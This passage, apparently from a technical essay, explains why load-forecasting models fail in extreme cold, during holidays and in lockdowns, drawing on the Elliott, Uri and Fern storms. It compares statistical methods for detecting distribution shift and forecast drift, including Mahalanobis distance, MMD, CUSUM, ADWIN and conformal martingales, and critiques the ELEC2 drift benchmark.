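Training on the metered load would be worse than having no data. Suppose the toy grid needs 80 GW at −10°C but can supply only 60 GW. The meters then record 60 GW at −10°C and 70 GW at −5°C. A model fitted to these numbers would learn that demand falls in extreme cold, so it would forecast low load when operators most need to prepare for high demand.

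Leaving those days out avoids the mistake, but the model then has to extrapolate, as it did before. A back-cast replaces the missing labels with the older model's guesses. If the old model's curve was too flat, the new model's will be too, and no measurement exists that could reveal the error. The metered load still provides a lower bound, since true demand on those days can't have been less than what customers used. Statisticians call such data censored and have methods for fitting models to them, but a lower bound contains much less information than a measurement.

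The gap is also systematic, because blackouts are most likely in the conditions for which load models have the least training data. The emergency that shows a model is out of distribution can therefore also destroy the data needed to correct it.

Elliott filled some of the gap, because Texas got through it without a grid emergency. The labels from those days are still imperfect, since large customers such as data centres and cryptocurrency miners cut their use by up to 1.4 GW when prices rose. They also don't cover cold as severe as the worst of Uri, when Dallas fell to −2°F (−19°C), compared with a low of 11°F (−12°C) during Elliott.

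### Fern: a forecast that was too high

Before Fern, the error went the other way, and PJM's forecast was too high. On January 22, 2026, PJM forecast a load of 147 GW for the morning of January 27, which would have broken its winter record. The highest load of the whole event was an instantaneous reading of 140,049 MW on January 29, according to PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026). The highest hourly average was just under 140 GW. The forecast and the peak are for different mornings, so the 7 GW difference between them is not the error for either day.

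Smith and Kimmel report that PJM's day-ahead forecast of peak demand was 7.65% too high on January 27 and 5.41% too high on January 28. The average error at the daily peak for the month was only 1.87%. Alison Silverstein, a consultant who has worked for federal and Texas regulators, had criticised this kind of average in S&P Global's article on Elliott, arguing that "what matters is not the mean but the misses".

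Most of the error on January 27 probably came from the weather forecast. PJM's effective temperature, which takes wind into account, was 6°F (3.3°C) higher than the forecast of January 22. PJM attributed the difference between the 147 GW forecast and the January 2025 record of 144 GW to about 2 GW of demand growth and another 2 GW from temperatures 2°F colder than on the record day. That implies roughly 1 GW per degree Fahrenheit, so a miss of 6°F would account for about 6 GW. If the true peak was around 135 GW, the day-ahead error of 7.65% was about 10 GW, which leaves some 4 GW for other causes. This calculation is rough because PJM's figures are rounded and the temperature forecast may have improved between January 22 and 26.

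Fern is also the weakest of the three cases for calling the load model out of distribution. The lowest effective temperature, averaged over PJM's region, was 0°F (−18°C), the same as in January 2025 and warmer than the −7°F (−22°C) during Elliott, and PJM had metered load from both earlier events. But the cold lasted unusually long. *Winter Storm Fern* (Romero Luna, 2026), a report for PJM's independent market monitor, gives an average load of 125.6 GW over ten days, 5.6% more than in any earlier ten-day period. The monitor also put the extra payments to generators over those days at $805 million.

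As with Uri, some decisions depended on forecasts made days in advance. Gas traders again had to cover a whole weekend at once, so PJM had to choose gas plants by 9 a.m. on Friday, January 23, for a period that ended on Tuesday morning. Tuesday's peak was still four days away, and the forecast made the day before the deadline was 6°F too cold.

### School closures came after the deadline

PJM's second explanation was that schools and offices had closed. The closures coincided with the extreme cold and lowered demand in a way that the load model's usual inputs don't show, as in case A of the toy grid.

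Schools announce closures too late for PJM's day-ahead forecast, which PJM has to publish by 1 p.m. The announcements come between about 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., before the morning peak between 7 and 9 a.m. They don't reach PJM in one place or a common format, and its staff find it hard to convert them into megawatts. The staff also think remote work has made closures more common, in which case past snowstorms would understate the effect. They write that they understand the effect of temperature on their forecast errors better than the effect of closures.

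A smaller miss earlier that month suggests that the load model's forecasts could also be too high for reasons other than errors in the weather forecast. Smith and Kimmel report that on January 20, the day after a public holiday, PJM's peak forecast was more than 3% too high although temperatures were colder than expected. Colder weather should have raised the load, so weather error can't explain the miss.

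Texas had the same two problems during Fern. According to ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026), demand was lower than forecast because cloud cover kept parts of the state slightly warmer and because widespread school and business closures reduced load, mainly during the day. ERCOT does not estimate how much each contributed.

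## Can a model's inputs give warning before it errs?

Before Winter Storm Elliott, weather forecasts showed temperatures that were absent from the load models' training data. An operator can check for such cases automatically by comparing a model's new inputs with its training data. This needs no labels, so the operator can do it before relying on the load forecast. Several methods of comparison exist, and they give different results when each input is familiar but the combination is new.

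### A cold holiday, checked several ways

Suppose the toy grid's model has a second input, which equals 1 on holidays and 0 on other days. The training data cover 1,000 days with temperatures between −5°C and 15°C. A hundred of those days were holidays, all between 6°C and 13°C. Each training day is within 1°C of another day of the same kind, holiday or non-holiday. Tomorrow is a holiday, and the forecast temperature is −4°C.

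A range check compares each input with its own past limits. If the training data include both −4°C and holidays, the check won't flag a holiday at −4°C, even if that combination is new. *Causal Feature Selection for Weather-Driven Residential Load Forecasting* (2025) used a stricter version, with limits set at the 5th and 95th percentiles of hourly temperature and precipitation over about five years of each city's history. It used these limits to flag 24-hour periods in the following year. They pick out unusual weather rather than new weather, since a tenth of the temperatures in the training data already lie outside them.

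The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a day is from the average day, allowing for how much each input varies and how the inputs move together. If $\mu$ is the average of the training inputs and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, then

$$
d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}.
$$

For two inputs with correlation $\rho$, lying $z_1$ and $z_2$ standard deviations from their averages, this becomes

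$$
d^2=\frac{z_1^2-2\rho z_1z_2+z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}.
$$

Suppose the average temperature is 5°C, with a standard deviation of 5°C. One day in ten is a holiday, so the holiday input has an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Temperature and the holiday input have a correlation of 0.3 because past holidays were mild. Tomorrow has $z_1=-1.8$ and $z_2=3$, so $d=4.1$. The largest distance of any past day is 3.1, so an alarm set at the past maximum goes off. An alarm set at 2.5 would go off on every holiday, because the method gives rare days a large distance.

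A nearest-neighbour check looks for the most similar past day instead. If the operator divides each input by its standard deviation, 5°C counts as 1 and the difference between a holiday and a working day counts as 3.3. The nearest past day is then a holiday at 6°C, 2.0 away, whereas every past day is within 0.2 of its own nearest neighbour. Without this scaling, the holiday difference counts for no more than 1°C, so a working day at −4°C looks like a close match and the check misses the problem.

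Two-sample tests compare a batch of new days with a batch of old ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test handles one input at a time. If 20% of old days and 60% of new days were below freezing, the gap at 0°C is 40 percentage points, and the test uses the largest such gap at any temperature. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) handles all inputs together. It scores the similarity $k$ of each pair of days, from nearly 0 for very different days to 1 for identical ones, and combines three averages:

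$$
\text{MMD}^2=\bar k_{\text{old,old}}+\bar k_{\text{new,new}}-2\,\bar k_{\text{old,new}}.
$$

If old and new days are alike, the average similarity among old days, among new days, and between the two groups might be 0.5 in each case, and the result is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. If new days resemble each other (0.9) but not the old ones (0.1), the result is 0.5 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.2. To see whether a value could be due to chance, the operator shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and recalculates it each time. The operator can also train a classifier to tell old days from new ones, then test it on days held back from training. If it does clearly better than guessing, the two groups differ.

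None of these tests can detect a shift from tomorrow's inputs alone. MMD, for example, would have no pairs of new days to average. Suppose instead that we have data for all of next year, and it has the same temperatures and the same number of holidays, but the holidays now fall on the cold days. Separate KS tests on temperature and holidays would find no change. MMD or a flexible classifier could find it, given enough days.

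The last method compares several models that fit the training data about equally well. The toy grid's two models both forecast 69 GW for a working day at −4°C. For a holiday, Model 1 subtracts 5 GW at any temperature, while Model 2 subtracts 5 GW at 9.5°C and 0.3 GW less for each degree colder. On past holidays, their forecasts were never much more than 1 GW apart. For tomorrow, a holiday at −4°C, they forecast 64 GW and 68 GW.

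| Check | Past days | The cold holiday | Warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of each input | −5°C to 15°C, holiday or not | −4°C, holiday | No |
| Mahalanobis distance | at most 3.1 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Nearest neighbour, scaled | at most 0.2 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Nearest neighbour, raw units | at most 1 | 1 | No |
| Two-sample test | – | one day is too few | No |
| Disagreement of two models | about 1 GW | 4 GW | Yes |

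Disagreement between models is measured in gigawatts, so an operator can tell whether it is large enough to matter. However, it misses errors that the models share. Two models that both subtract a fixed 5 GW would agree on 64 GW, however wrong that was. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) offers some evidence for the method on load data. The spread among sampled versions of one network grew when a heatwave took temperatures outside the training range.

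### The storm

Most of these checks would have flagged Elliott. Its temperatures were outside the range of PJM's training data, so even a range check would have been enough. A MISO spokesperson told S&P Global that MISO had searched past Decembers for a similar day and found none. This was in effect a nearest-neighbour check made after the event. MISO could have made it beforehand, because it used only the weather forecast and old records.

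A check for unfamiliar inputs should compare them only with the days the model was trained on. A search of PJM's whole archive might have found a match in the polar vortex of 2014 and given no warning, even though that event was missing from its models' training data.

Whether a check gives warning also depends on which inputs it uses. To detect a plunge in temperature like Elliott's, it needs the change over about 12 hours as an input. Fern's cold was unusual for how long it lasted, which a single day's temperature doesn't show.

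### Why the same checks miss a lockdown

On the first day of a lockdown, the weather and the calendar look ordinary, and every method above gives the answer it would give on any other such day. This follows from what the methods use. Let $A(x)$ be 1 if a check raises an alarm for inputs $x$ and 0 otherwise. The probability of an alarm is

$$
\Pr(\text{alarm})=\int A(x)\,P(x)\,dx,
$$

and $P(y\mid x)$ does not appear in it. If a lockdown changes only $P(y\mid x)$, a check that raises a false alarm in 5% of ordinary weeks will raise an alarm in 5% of lockdown weeks. More data or a better test can't help. Disagreement between models has the same limit, because the models receive the same inputs as before and give the same forecasts.

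Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* with 20 artificial data streams from five generators, built so that only $P(y\mid x)$ changed. Tests on each input separately detected nothing for four of the generators, and detected a change for the fifth only because that generator had accidentally altered a column. MMD and related tests detected the change for all five, but they were also given the true class as a column, so they were not testing inputs alone.

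Yesterday's load is a partial exception, because from the second day of a shift, checking it against the temperature can reveal that the two no longer fit. But yesterday's load is also the label for yesterday's forecast, so it arrives only after the operator has used the first bad forecast, and the check is in effect a test of the model's errors.

### Mobility data as a warning

An operator can make a lockdown visible in the input distribution, $P(x)$, by adding an input that changes when a lockdown begins. Chen and colleagues used the mobility indexes that Google and Apple published during the pandemic. In Boston, load fell by more than 25% between mid-February and mid-April 2020. Temperature explained little of the drop, but Apple's driving index and Google's transit index fell at the same time.

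The indexes also improved forecasts. Chen and colleagues trained two neural networks for each of twelve regions, one with mobility data and one without. They trained the networks on data from February 15 to April 30 and tested them on the first half of May. The network with mobility data had the lower error in all twelve regions. In Chicago, its error was 4.1%, compared with 17.9% for the network without it.

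Mobility data would have been less useful as a warning. Nobody forecasts mobility, so the indexes show that people have stayed at home only after they have done so, when the meters show it too. The public indexes also had almost no history. Google's baseline was the five weeks from January 3, 2020, which showed little about how the index behaved in a normal spring or on a holiday. Wang and Wang concluded that mobility data could not be used immediately after New York's stay-at-home order. Over the following ten weeks, their networks had errors of 4.8–5.3% with mobility data and 4.0–4.3% with weather data.

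France's energy crisis tested whether mobility data would also reveal a different kind of shift. Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023), in *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, found that demand between October 10, 2022 and March 1, 2023 was 10.6% lower than temperature and season would suggest. They had data from the mobile network operator Orange, including an index of how many people were at work. Adding these data to a generalized additive model that was never updated lowered its error only from 3.5% to 3.3%. The gain was larger for models that kept adapting. The frozen model's small improvement makes sense if many people saved energy by turning down the heating while still going to work.

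Google stopped updating its reports in mid-October 2022, within days of the start of that drop, so an operator that had built a lockdown alarm on them would have lost it just as the next large shift began.

### How many new cases a test needs

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) made the standard early comparison of these tests in *Failing Loudly*. They altered two sets of images in ten ways, for example by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing most examples of one class, and measured how often each test detected the change. They ran KS tests on many features at once, which raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent inputs and a 1% false-alarm rate for each, about 18% of ordinary batches would set off at least one alarm. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of inputs, but this makes each test less sensitive.

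Separate KS tests with this correction did about as well as MMD, which surprised the researchers. The best method applied the KS tests to the outputs of an image classifier instead of the raw pixels. Given 10 new images, it detected 19% of shifts, rising to 47% with 100 images and 79% with 10,000. A classifier trained to tell old images from new ones detected 1%, 21% and 67% with the same numbers of images.

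These numbers are discouraging for a grid, where a storm lasts a few days. Counting hours instead of days gives a larger sample, but neighbouring hours are so alike that each adds little information. Rabanser and colleagues left correlated data of this kind to future work.

Later methods need fewer cases. Detectron, from 2023, trains extra classifiers to agree with the original on familiar data and disagree with it on the new data. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) explains that disagreeing is hard when the original's training generalises to the new cases, so easy disagreement is a sign of shift. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) removed the extra training in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. Their method, D3M, samples many versions of a model's predictions and finds the version that disagrees most often with the average prediction. It raises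 an alarm if that version's disagreement rate is higher than nearly all the rates found in the same way on familiar data.

The comparison used shifts known to reduce accuracy and allowed false alarms 10% of the time. One test used tissue images from different hospitals, and another used a rebuilt version of a common image benchmark.

| Share of shifts detected | Tissue, 10 images | Tissue, 50 images | Benchmark, 10 images | Benchmark, 50 images |
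|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance (a variant) | 16% | 89% | 5% | 4% |
| Old-or-new classifier | 11% | 59% | 3% | 4% |
| MMD (a variant) | 42% | 69% | 24% | 5% |
| Ordinary ensemble of models | 14% | 82% | 33% | 68% |
| Detectron | 97% | 96% | 37% | 83% |
| D3M | 89% | 99% | 40% | 74% |

On the benchmark, the distance and classifier methods did no better than random alarms, while the methods based on disagreement detected most of the shifts using 50 images. The ranking was different on heart disease records, where the old-or-new classifier detected 98% of shifts using 50 patients and D3M detected 69%, with large differences between runs.

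### Unusual inputs that do no harm

One objection is that many unusual inputs are harmless. For example, Rabanser and colleagues' own tests detected a difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, because the sixes were drawn at slightly different angles. This did not affect the classifier's accuracy. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) argues more generally that tests on inputs can be too sensitive because they don't measure how well the model performs.

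Some alarms go off when conditions are normal. Pullu and colleagues also ran five tests on a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol, after adding artificial changes to part of it. Three of the tests raised an alarm on at least 98% of the unaltered stretches. For the KS test, the cause was columns resembling identification numbers, whose values differ between any two parts of the table. The long-term trend in EDF's model causes a similar problem. Its input is time, and every new day lies outside the training range, so a monitor has to leave that input out.

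*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) counts a shift as harmful only if the model's expected loss rises too far above its normal level. This is the right target, but loss depends on labels, so the method gives up the main advantage of checking inputs, which is that it needs no labels.

Monitoring disagreement is a compromise, since disagreement responds to new inputs only if they leave the prediction in doubt. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on hospital records, using a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and monitored it over later half-years, when the patients changed but accuracy hardly did. Their disagreement monitor, D3M, raised few alarms, and fewer than the other methods. When they instead trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added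 other age groups to the monitored data, accuracy fell and all the methods detected the shift.

For a grid, I would expect the objection to matter less in extreme cold than in ordinary weather. -->

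## How quickly do forecast errors reveal a shift?

Input checks can't detect a lockdown, but forecast errors can show it once the meters have recorded the actual load. Forecasts miss by a percent or two even in normal times, so one bad day proves little. Waiting for more bad days makes the alarm more reliable but delays it.

An operator can keep weather forecast errors out of the test by using the back-cast error, $m(w)-y$, which is available as soon as the weather and the load are known.

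### The CUSUM rule

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, dates from the 1950s, and factories use it to notice when a machine has drifted out of adjustment. The operator first standardises each day's error (forecast minus true load) by subtracting the usual average error and dividing by the usual standard deviation. If $z_t$ is the result for day $t$, the rule is

$$
S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+z_t-k),
$$

with an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ comes off every day. Ordinary errors average zero, so the allowance keeps pulling the sum back to zero, and only errors that persist in one direction build it up. This sum detects forecasts that are too high. A second sum, with $-z_t$ in place of $z_t$, detects forecasts that are too low, and running both makes the rule two-sided.

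Here are ten days with $k=0.5$ and $h=5$, starting from a sum of zero. All three cases use the same invented random errors. The second adds one standard deviation to every error and the third adds three.

| Day | $z$, no shift | $S$ | $z$, shift of 1 | $S$ | $z$, shift of 3 | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 2 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.7 | **7.7** |
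| 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 2.3 | | |
| 5 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.5 | | |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 4.2 | | |
| 7 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 4.1 | | |
| 8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 4.4 | | |
| 9 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 4.8 | | |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.6 | **5.9** | | |

The larger shift sets off the alarm on day 3 and the smaller one on day 10. None of the smaller shift's errors would look alarming alone, since even the largest is 2.2, and errors that large occur every month or two in normal operation.

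The French lockdown was close to the larger shift. For normally distributed errors, the average absolute error is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the French model's usual average error of 1.39% implies a standard deviation of about 1.7% of load. In the first month of lockdown, the average error was 4.83%, mostly in one direction, a shift of nearly three standard deviations. A CUSUM started on March 16 would probably have raised an alarm by March 18 or 19.

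### Delay against false alarms

Statisticians measure a detector by its average run length, the average number of observations before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a shift. Tables from the software company SAS give these values for the two-sided rule with $k=0.5$:

| Threshold $h$ | Between false alarms | To detect a shift of 1 | To detect a shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
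| 3 | 58.8 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 167.7 | 8.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 465.4 | 10.4 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 1,276.6 | 12.4 | 3.0 |

The alarms on days 10 and 3 in the worked example were therefore typical. The one-sided rule raises half as many false alarms, one per 931 observations at $h=5$.

False alarms that average 465 days apart can still come much sooner, because the gaps between them vary widely. If they arrive at a roughly constant rate, the chance of at least one in a year is about 54%.

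Still, the trade-off is favourable, because each extra point of threshold adds about two days of delay for the smaller shift and makes false alarms nearly three times rarer. Theory predicts a similar trade-off. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) constructs detectors whose delay is at most about $\ln(\text{ARL})/D$, where ARL is the average run length to a false alarm and $D$ measures how different the data are before and after the change. It also proves that no detector can do better in the long run. For normal errors that shift by $\delta$ standard deviations, $D=\delta^2/2$. Making false alarms ten times rarer then adds 4.6 observations to the delay for a shift of one standard deviation, but about half an observation for a shift of three.

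In *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides, Bourazas (2026) recommends setting $k$ to half the size of the shift to be caught, which gives the shortest delay for that shift at a given rate of false alarms. With $k=1.5$ and $h=1.9$, the SAS tables show a delay of 1.9 observations for a shift of three standard deviations, and 881 observations between false alarms. Both are better than with $k=0.5$ and $h=5$, but a shift of one standard deviation takes 34 observations to detect instead of 10.

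A cruder rule raises an alarm whenever a single error is more than three standard deviations from zero. It detects the larger shift in two days on average, slightly faster than the CUSUM with $k=0.5$. For the smaller shift, the error has only a 2.3% chance of exceeding the threshold each day, so detection takes about 44 days on average.

An operator who already suspects a shift can start the sum halfway to the threshold. SigmaXL, another software company, calculates that this cuts the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.4, while the average interval between false alarms falls only to 430 observations. A French forecaster who saw Italian demand fall in the second week of March 2020 would have had good reason to do this.

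### Errors that come in streaks

These tables apply to errors that are independent from one day to the next, which load forecast errors usually aren't. If a model gets the effect of a cloudy week wrong, its errors will probably be in the same direction for several days. Obst and colleagues found this pattern in the French errors and, in some versions of their model, used recent errors to correct the next forecast.

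Streaks look like shifts to a rule that adds errors up. Suppose neighbouring errors have a correlation of $\rho$, which fades geometrically over longer gaps. The variance of a long sum of errors is then larger than for independent errors by a factor of

$$
\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho},
$$

which is 3 when $\rho=0.5$. The sum wanders further by chance and crosses the threshold more often. Tyagi and Yadav (2021), in *Modified Mixed Exponentially Weighted Moving Average-Cumulative Sum Control Charts for Autocorrelated Process*, quote the early verdict of Johnson and Bagshaw that CUSUM is "not robust with respect to departures from independence". Their own simulations used a rule that combines CUSUM with a moving average. The average interval between false alarms fell from 631 observations when the data were independent to 72 when neighbouring observations had a correlation of 0.72.

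Predicting each error from the previous one and monitoring only what is left over removes the correlation but also much of the shift, as Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams*. Suppose the correlation is 0.6, and the operator subtracts 0.6 times yesterday's error from today's. A lasting shift appears at full size on the first day, but only 40% of it remains from the second day on. The leftover errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1, so a shift of one standard deviation becomes 1.25 on the first day and 0.5 afterwards. According to the SAS tables, a constant shift of 0.5 takes 38 observations to detect. A shift of three standard deviations becomes 3.75 and then 1.5, which without noise still produces an alarm on day 3.

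When demand shifts, a load model that takes yesterday's load as an input makes smaller errors after the first day, because that input already reflects the new demand. In the invented lockdown grid, the first forecast was 10 GW too high and the second only 4 GW too high. A slow or partial change in demand could therefore keep such a model slightly wrong for weeks without setting off an alarm.

Another remedy is to keep the original errors and raise the threshold. An operator can run the rule on several past years of errors and choose the $h$ that would have kept false alarms tolerable. This accounts for the correlation without a formula, although a few years contain too few false alarms for a precise estimate. Checking more often may also help. Box and Luceno (1998), in *Influence of the Sampling Interval, Decision Limit and Autocorrelation*, found that more frequent observations with a higher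 threshold can greatly reduce false alarms without affecting valid ones, even when neighbouring observations become moderately correlated.

### Page-Hinkley, DDM and ADWIN

Machine-learning researchers use several related detectors that need less advance knowledge of normal errors. The Page-Hinkley test takes each error, subtracts the average of all errors so far and a small allowance, and adds the result to a running total. It raises an alarm when the total rises a set amount above its lowest point.

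The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama and colleagues introduced in 2004, tracks a classifier's share of wrong predictions $p$ and its standard error $s=\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ after $n$ predictions. It stores their values when $p+s$ is lowest as $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$. It gives a warning when $p+s$ reaches $p_{\min}+2s_{\min}$ and signals drift at $p_{\min}+3s_{\min}$. If $p+s$ was lowest after 900 predictions, 10% of them wrong, then $s_{\min}=0.01$ and the two limits are 12% and 13%.

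Because DDM averages the error rate over every prediction since its last reset, it detects drift more slowly after a long stable period. If the classifier's error rate jumps to 30% after those 900 predictions, DDM detects the drift about 100 predictions later. If the jump comes after 9,000 predictions, detection takes nearly 300.

ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", avoids this by discarding old data. It keeps a window of recent errors and tests every way of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part, so the window shrinks after a change and grows while conditions are stable.

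### Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm

An average run length allows false alarms as long as they are rare. A stricter guarantee limits the probability of ever raising one, however long the monitoring lasts. Ordinary statistical tests don't provide this, because they assume a single look at the data. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated sequences of up to 1,000 observations in which nothing changed, and rechecked a standard confidence bound as new data arrived. At any single check, the bound was wrong in 10% of sequences, as intended, but the share of sequences in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%.

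Their own method tests whether a shift does harm, which they define as raising the model's average loss by more than a chosen tolerance. It has three parts:

- $U$, an upper bound on the model's normal average loss, calculated from labelled data set aside before deployment.
- $L_t$, a lower bound on the average loss since deployment, constructed to hold at all times $t$ simultaneously.
- A tolerance $\varepsilon$. The alarm goes off when $L_t > U+\varepsilon$.

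If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of ever failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits and then tested it on distorted ones, tolerating a rise in error of up to ten percentage points. Only one distortion, which looks mild to a person, was consistently harmful. In a second experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest consistently made the model's sets of candidate answers omit the correct one too often. The method therefore did not raise an alarm over visible changes that did little damage, whereas checks on the inputs often do.

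With only one observation a day, an operator may wait weeks for an alarm under this guarantee. Suppose the operator monitors the daily percentage error, capped at 10% because the method needs a bounded loss. Let $U$ be 1.5% and the tolerance one percentage point, so the alarm requires $L_t$ to exceed 2.5%. With the French lockdown error of 4.83%, the simplest such bound, Hoeffding's, would take 28 days to cross that threshold at a 5% failure rate. This version is valid only if the operator checks once, and a bound that holds at all times would take longer. Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds that tighten when losses vary little, which would shorten the wait. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay is also shorter when the loss increases by more.

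### Betting against the old pattern

CUSUM is designed for cases where the distributions before and after the change are known, as *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) points out. Conformal test martingales don't require knowing either distribution, because they use only the rank of each new error among earlier ones. They assume that the data are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the observations would have been equally likely.

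Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, describe the method as a bet. Let the score for each day be the true load minus the forecast, and let $p$ be the share of scores so far that are lower than today's, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, $p$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In a lockdown, load is below forecast, so most values of $p$ are small. A gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on small values multiplies it each day by

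$$
1-(p-0.5).
$$

Values of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.04 on three successive days give factors of 1.48, 1.40 and 1.46, and the money grows to about 3. If nothing has changed, the average factor is 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit. The money is then a martingale, and by Ville's inequality, an alarm that sounds when it reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever sounding falsely. Vovk and colleagues split the money between bets on small values, bets on large values and no bet, because the direction of the change is unknown.

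With this formula, no single day can multiply the money by more than 1.5. Growing from 1 to 100 therefore takes at least 12 daily observations, however extreme the errors are.

Vovk and colleagues tested the method by training models to predict quality scores for white wines and then switching to reds. With a neural network, the median delay before an alarm was 55 red wines. Using absolute instead of signed errors raised the delay to 88. For another type of model, the same change raised it from 156 to 720. The direction of an error is evidently very informative, as it was in Germany in 2020, when average errors changed sign. A martingale that used only the inputs raised an alarm sooner, after a median of 29 wines, because red wines differ chemically from whites. Inputs would not have this advantage on the first day of a lockdown.

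The method has two weaknesses. After a shift, the new cases join the comparison group and start to look normal, so the gambler's money can stop growing before it reaches the threshold. During a long period without a shift, the gambler gradually loses money and has to win it back before an alarm is possible. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay can grow in proportion to the length of that period. Their remedy starts a new bet at every observation and combines the results. In a simulation with a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, it detected the shift about 350 times faster when the shift came at the latest point they tried.

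Another objection, from Podkopaev and Ramdas, is that conformal martingales react to any change in the scores, so in their simulations a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one produced similar paths. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to separate the two. When inputs shift mildly, their method gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones, and the martingale stays low if this reweighting is enough to explain the new errors. A second martingale monitors the inputs alone. If both rise, the inputs are probably too far from the training data, as in the toy grid's extreme cold. If only the first rises, the relation between inputs and outcome has probably changed, as in a lockdown.

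Prinster and colleagues measured how long, on average, their method and Podkopaev and Ramdas's took to detect a concept shift in three datasets. The first two columns of figures show the delays when the chance of ever raising a false alarm is limited to 1%, and the last two show the delays when one false alarm is allowed per 20,000 observations on average.

| Data | WATCH, strict | Loss test, strict | WATCH, average | Loss test, average |
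|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the strict guarantee, WATCH was three to five times faster, possibly in part because the loss test recorded only whether the true value fell outside a prediction interval, not by how much. Under the looser guarantee the advantage shrank, and for bike rentals it disappeared. Unweighted martingales were just as fast as WATCH, so the weighting helps avoid unnecessary alarms but doesn't speed up detection.

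None of these guarantees carries over directly to daily load errors, which come in streaks. Podkopaev and Ramdas assume independent observations, and Vovk and colleagues assume exchangeable ones. Streaks violate both assumptions, so an operator would have to check the false alarm rate on past data.

### The electricity benchmark that rewarded false alarms

Researchers have often compared drift detectors on electricity prices rather than load. The dataset, ELEC2, comes from the market in New South Wales, Australia. It contains 45,312 half-hourly records from May 7, 1996 to December 5, 1998, according to *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (Ross, Adams and colleagues, 2012). The task is to predict whether the price goes up or down. Michael Harries published the data in 1999, and by January 2013 more than 40 experiments on concept drift had used them.

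That month, Žliobaitė (2013) pointed out in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* that repeating the last label, with no model, is right 85.3% of the time on ELEC2, because the "up" and "down" labels come in long runs. If successive labels were independent, the same rule would be right only 51% of the time.

This undermines the benchmark as a test of drift detection. Žliobaitė imagined a classifier that ignores all inputs and predicts whichever label has been more common since its last restart. Its drift detector raises alarms at random, and each alarm restarts the classifier. With no alarms, the classifier always predicts "down" and is right 58% of the time. With an alarm at every step, it repeats the last label and is right 85% of the time. Between these extremes, accuracy rises as false alarms become more frequent.

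Žliobaitė also collected 17 published accuracy results on ELEC2, 11 of which were below 85.3%. ADWIN scored 76.6%. DDM had the highest result, 89.6%, but that came from only part of the data. When Žliobaitė ran DDM on the whole set, it scored 82.7%.

A high score on ELEC2 is therefore weak evidence that a method detects drift. Ross and colleagues reported that adding a drift detector to a simple classifier raised its accuracy considerably, but restarting the classifier frequently could have done the same on these data. They acknowledged they couldn't tell whether the detector had found abrupt changes or gradual drift. The dataset doesn't record when drifts occurred, so nobody can check this or measure a detector's delay and false alarm rate. Researchers need data with known change times to compare detectors, as in the wine experiment. If they also compare accuracy, they need the repeat-the-last-label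 rule as a baseline.

Recent papers still use ELEC2. *Sequential Regression Learning with Randomized Algorithms* (2025) reports an error rate on it that settles at around 14.6% and suggests that its model adapts well to changing data, but repeating the last label gives an error rate of 14.7%. *AIBL* (2026), which proposes a memory-based learning method, is more careful and doesn't calculate recovery times for ELEC2, because the dataset has no marked drifts.

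The benchmark is also easier than day-ahead forecasting in one respect. In the usual set-up, the classifier receives each true label before it makes the next prediction, half an hour later. A day-ahead forecaster has to predict all of tomorrow before today is over.

### Twelve weeks against two days

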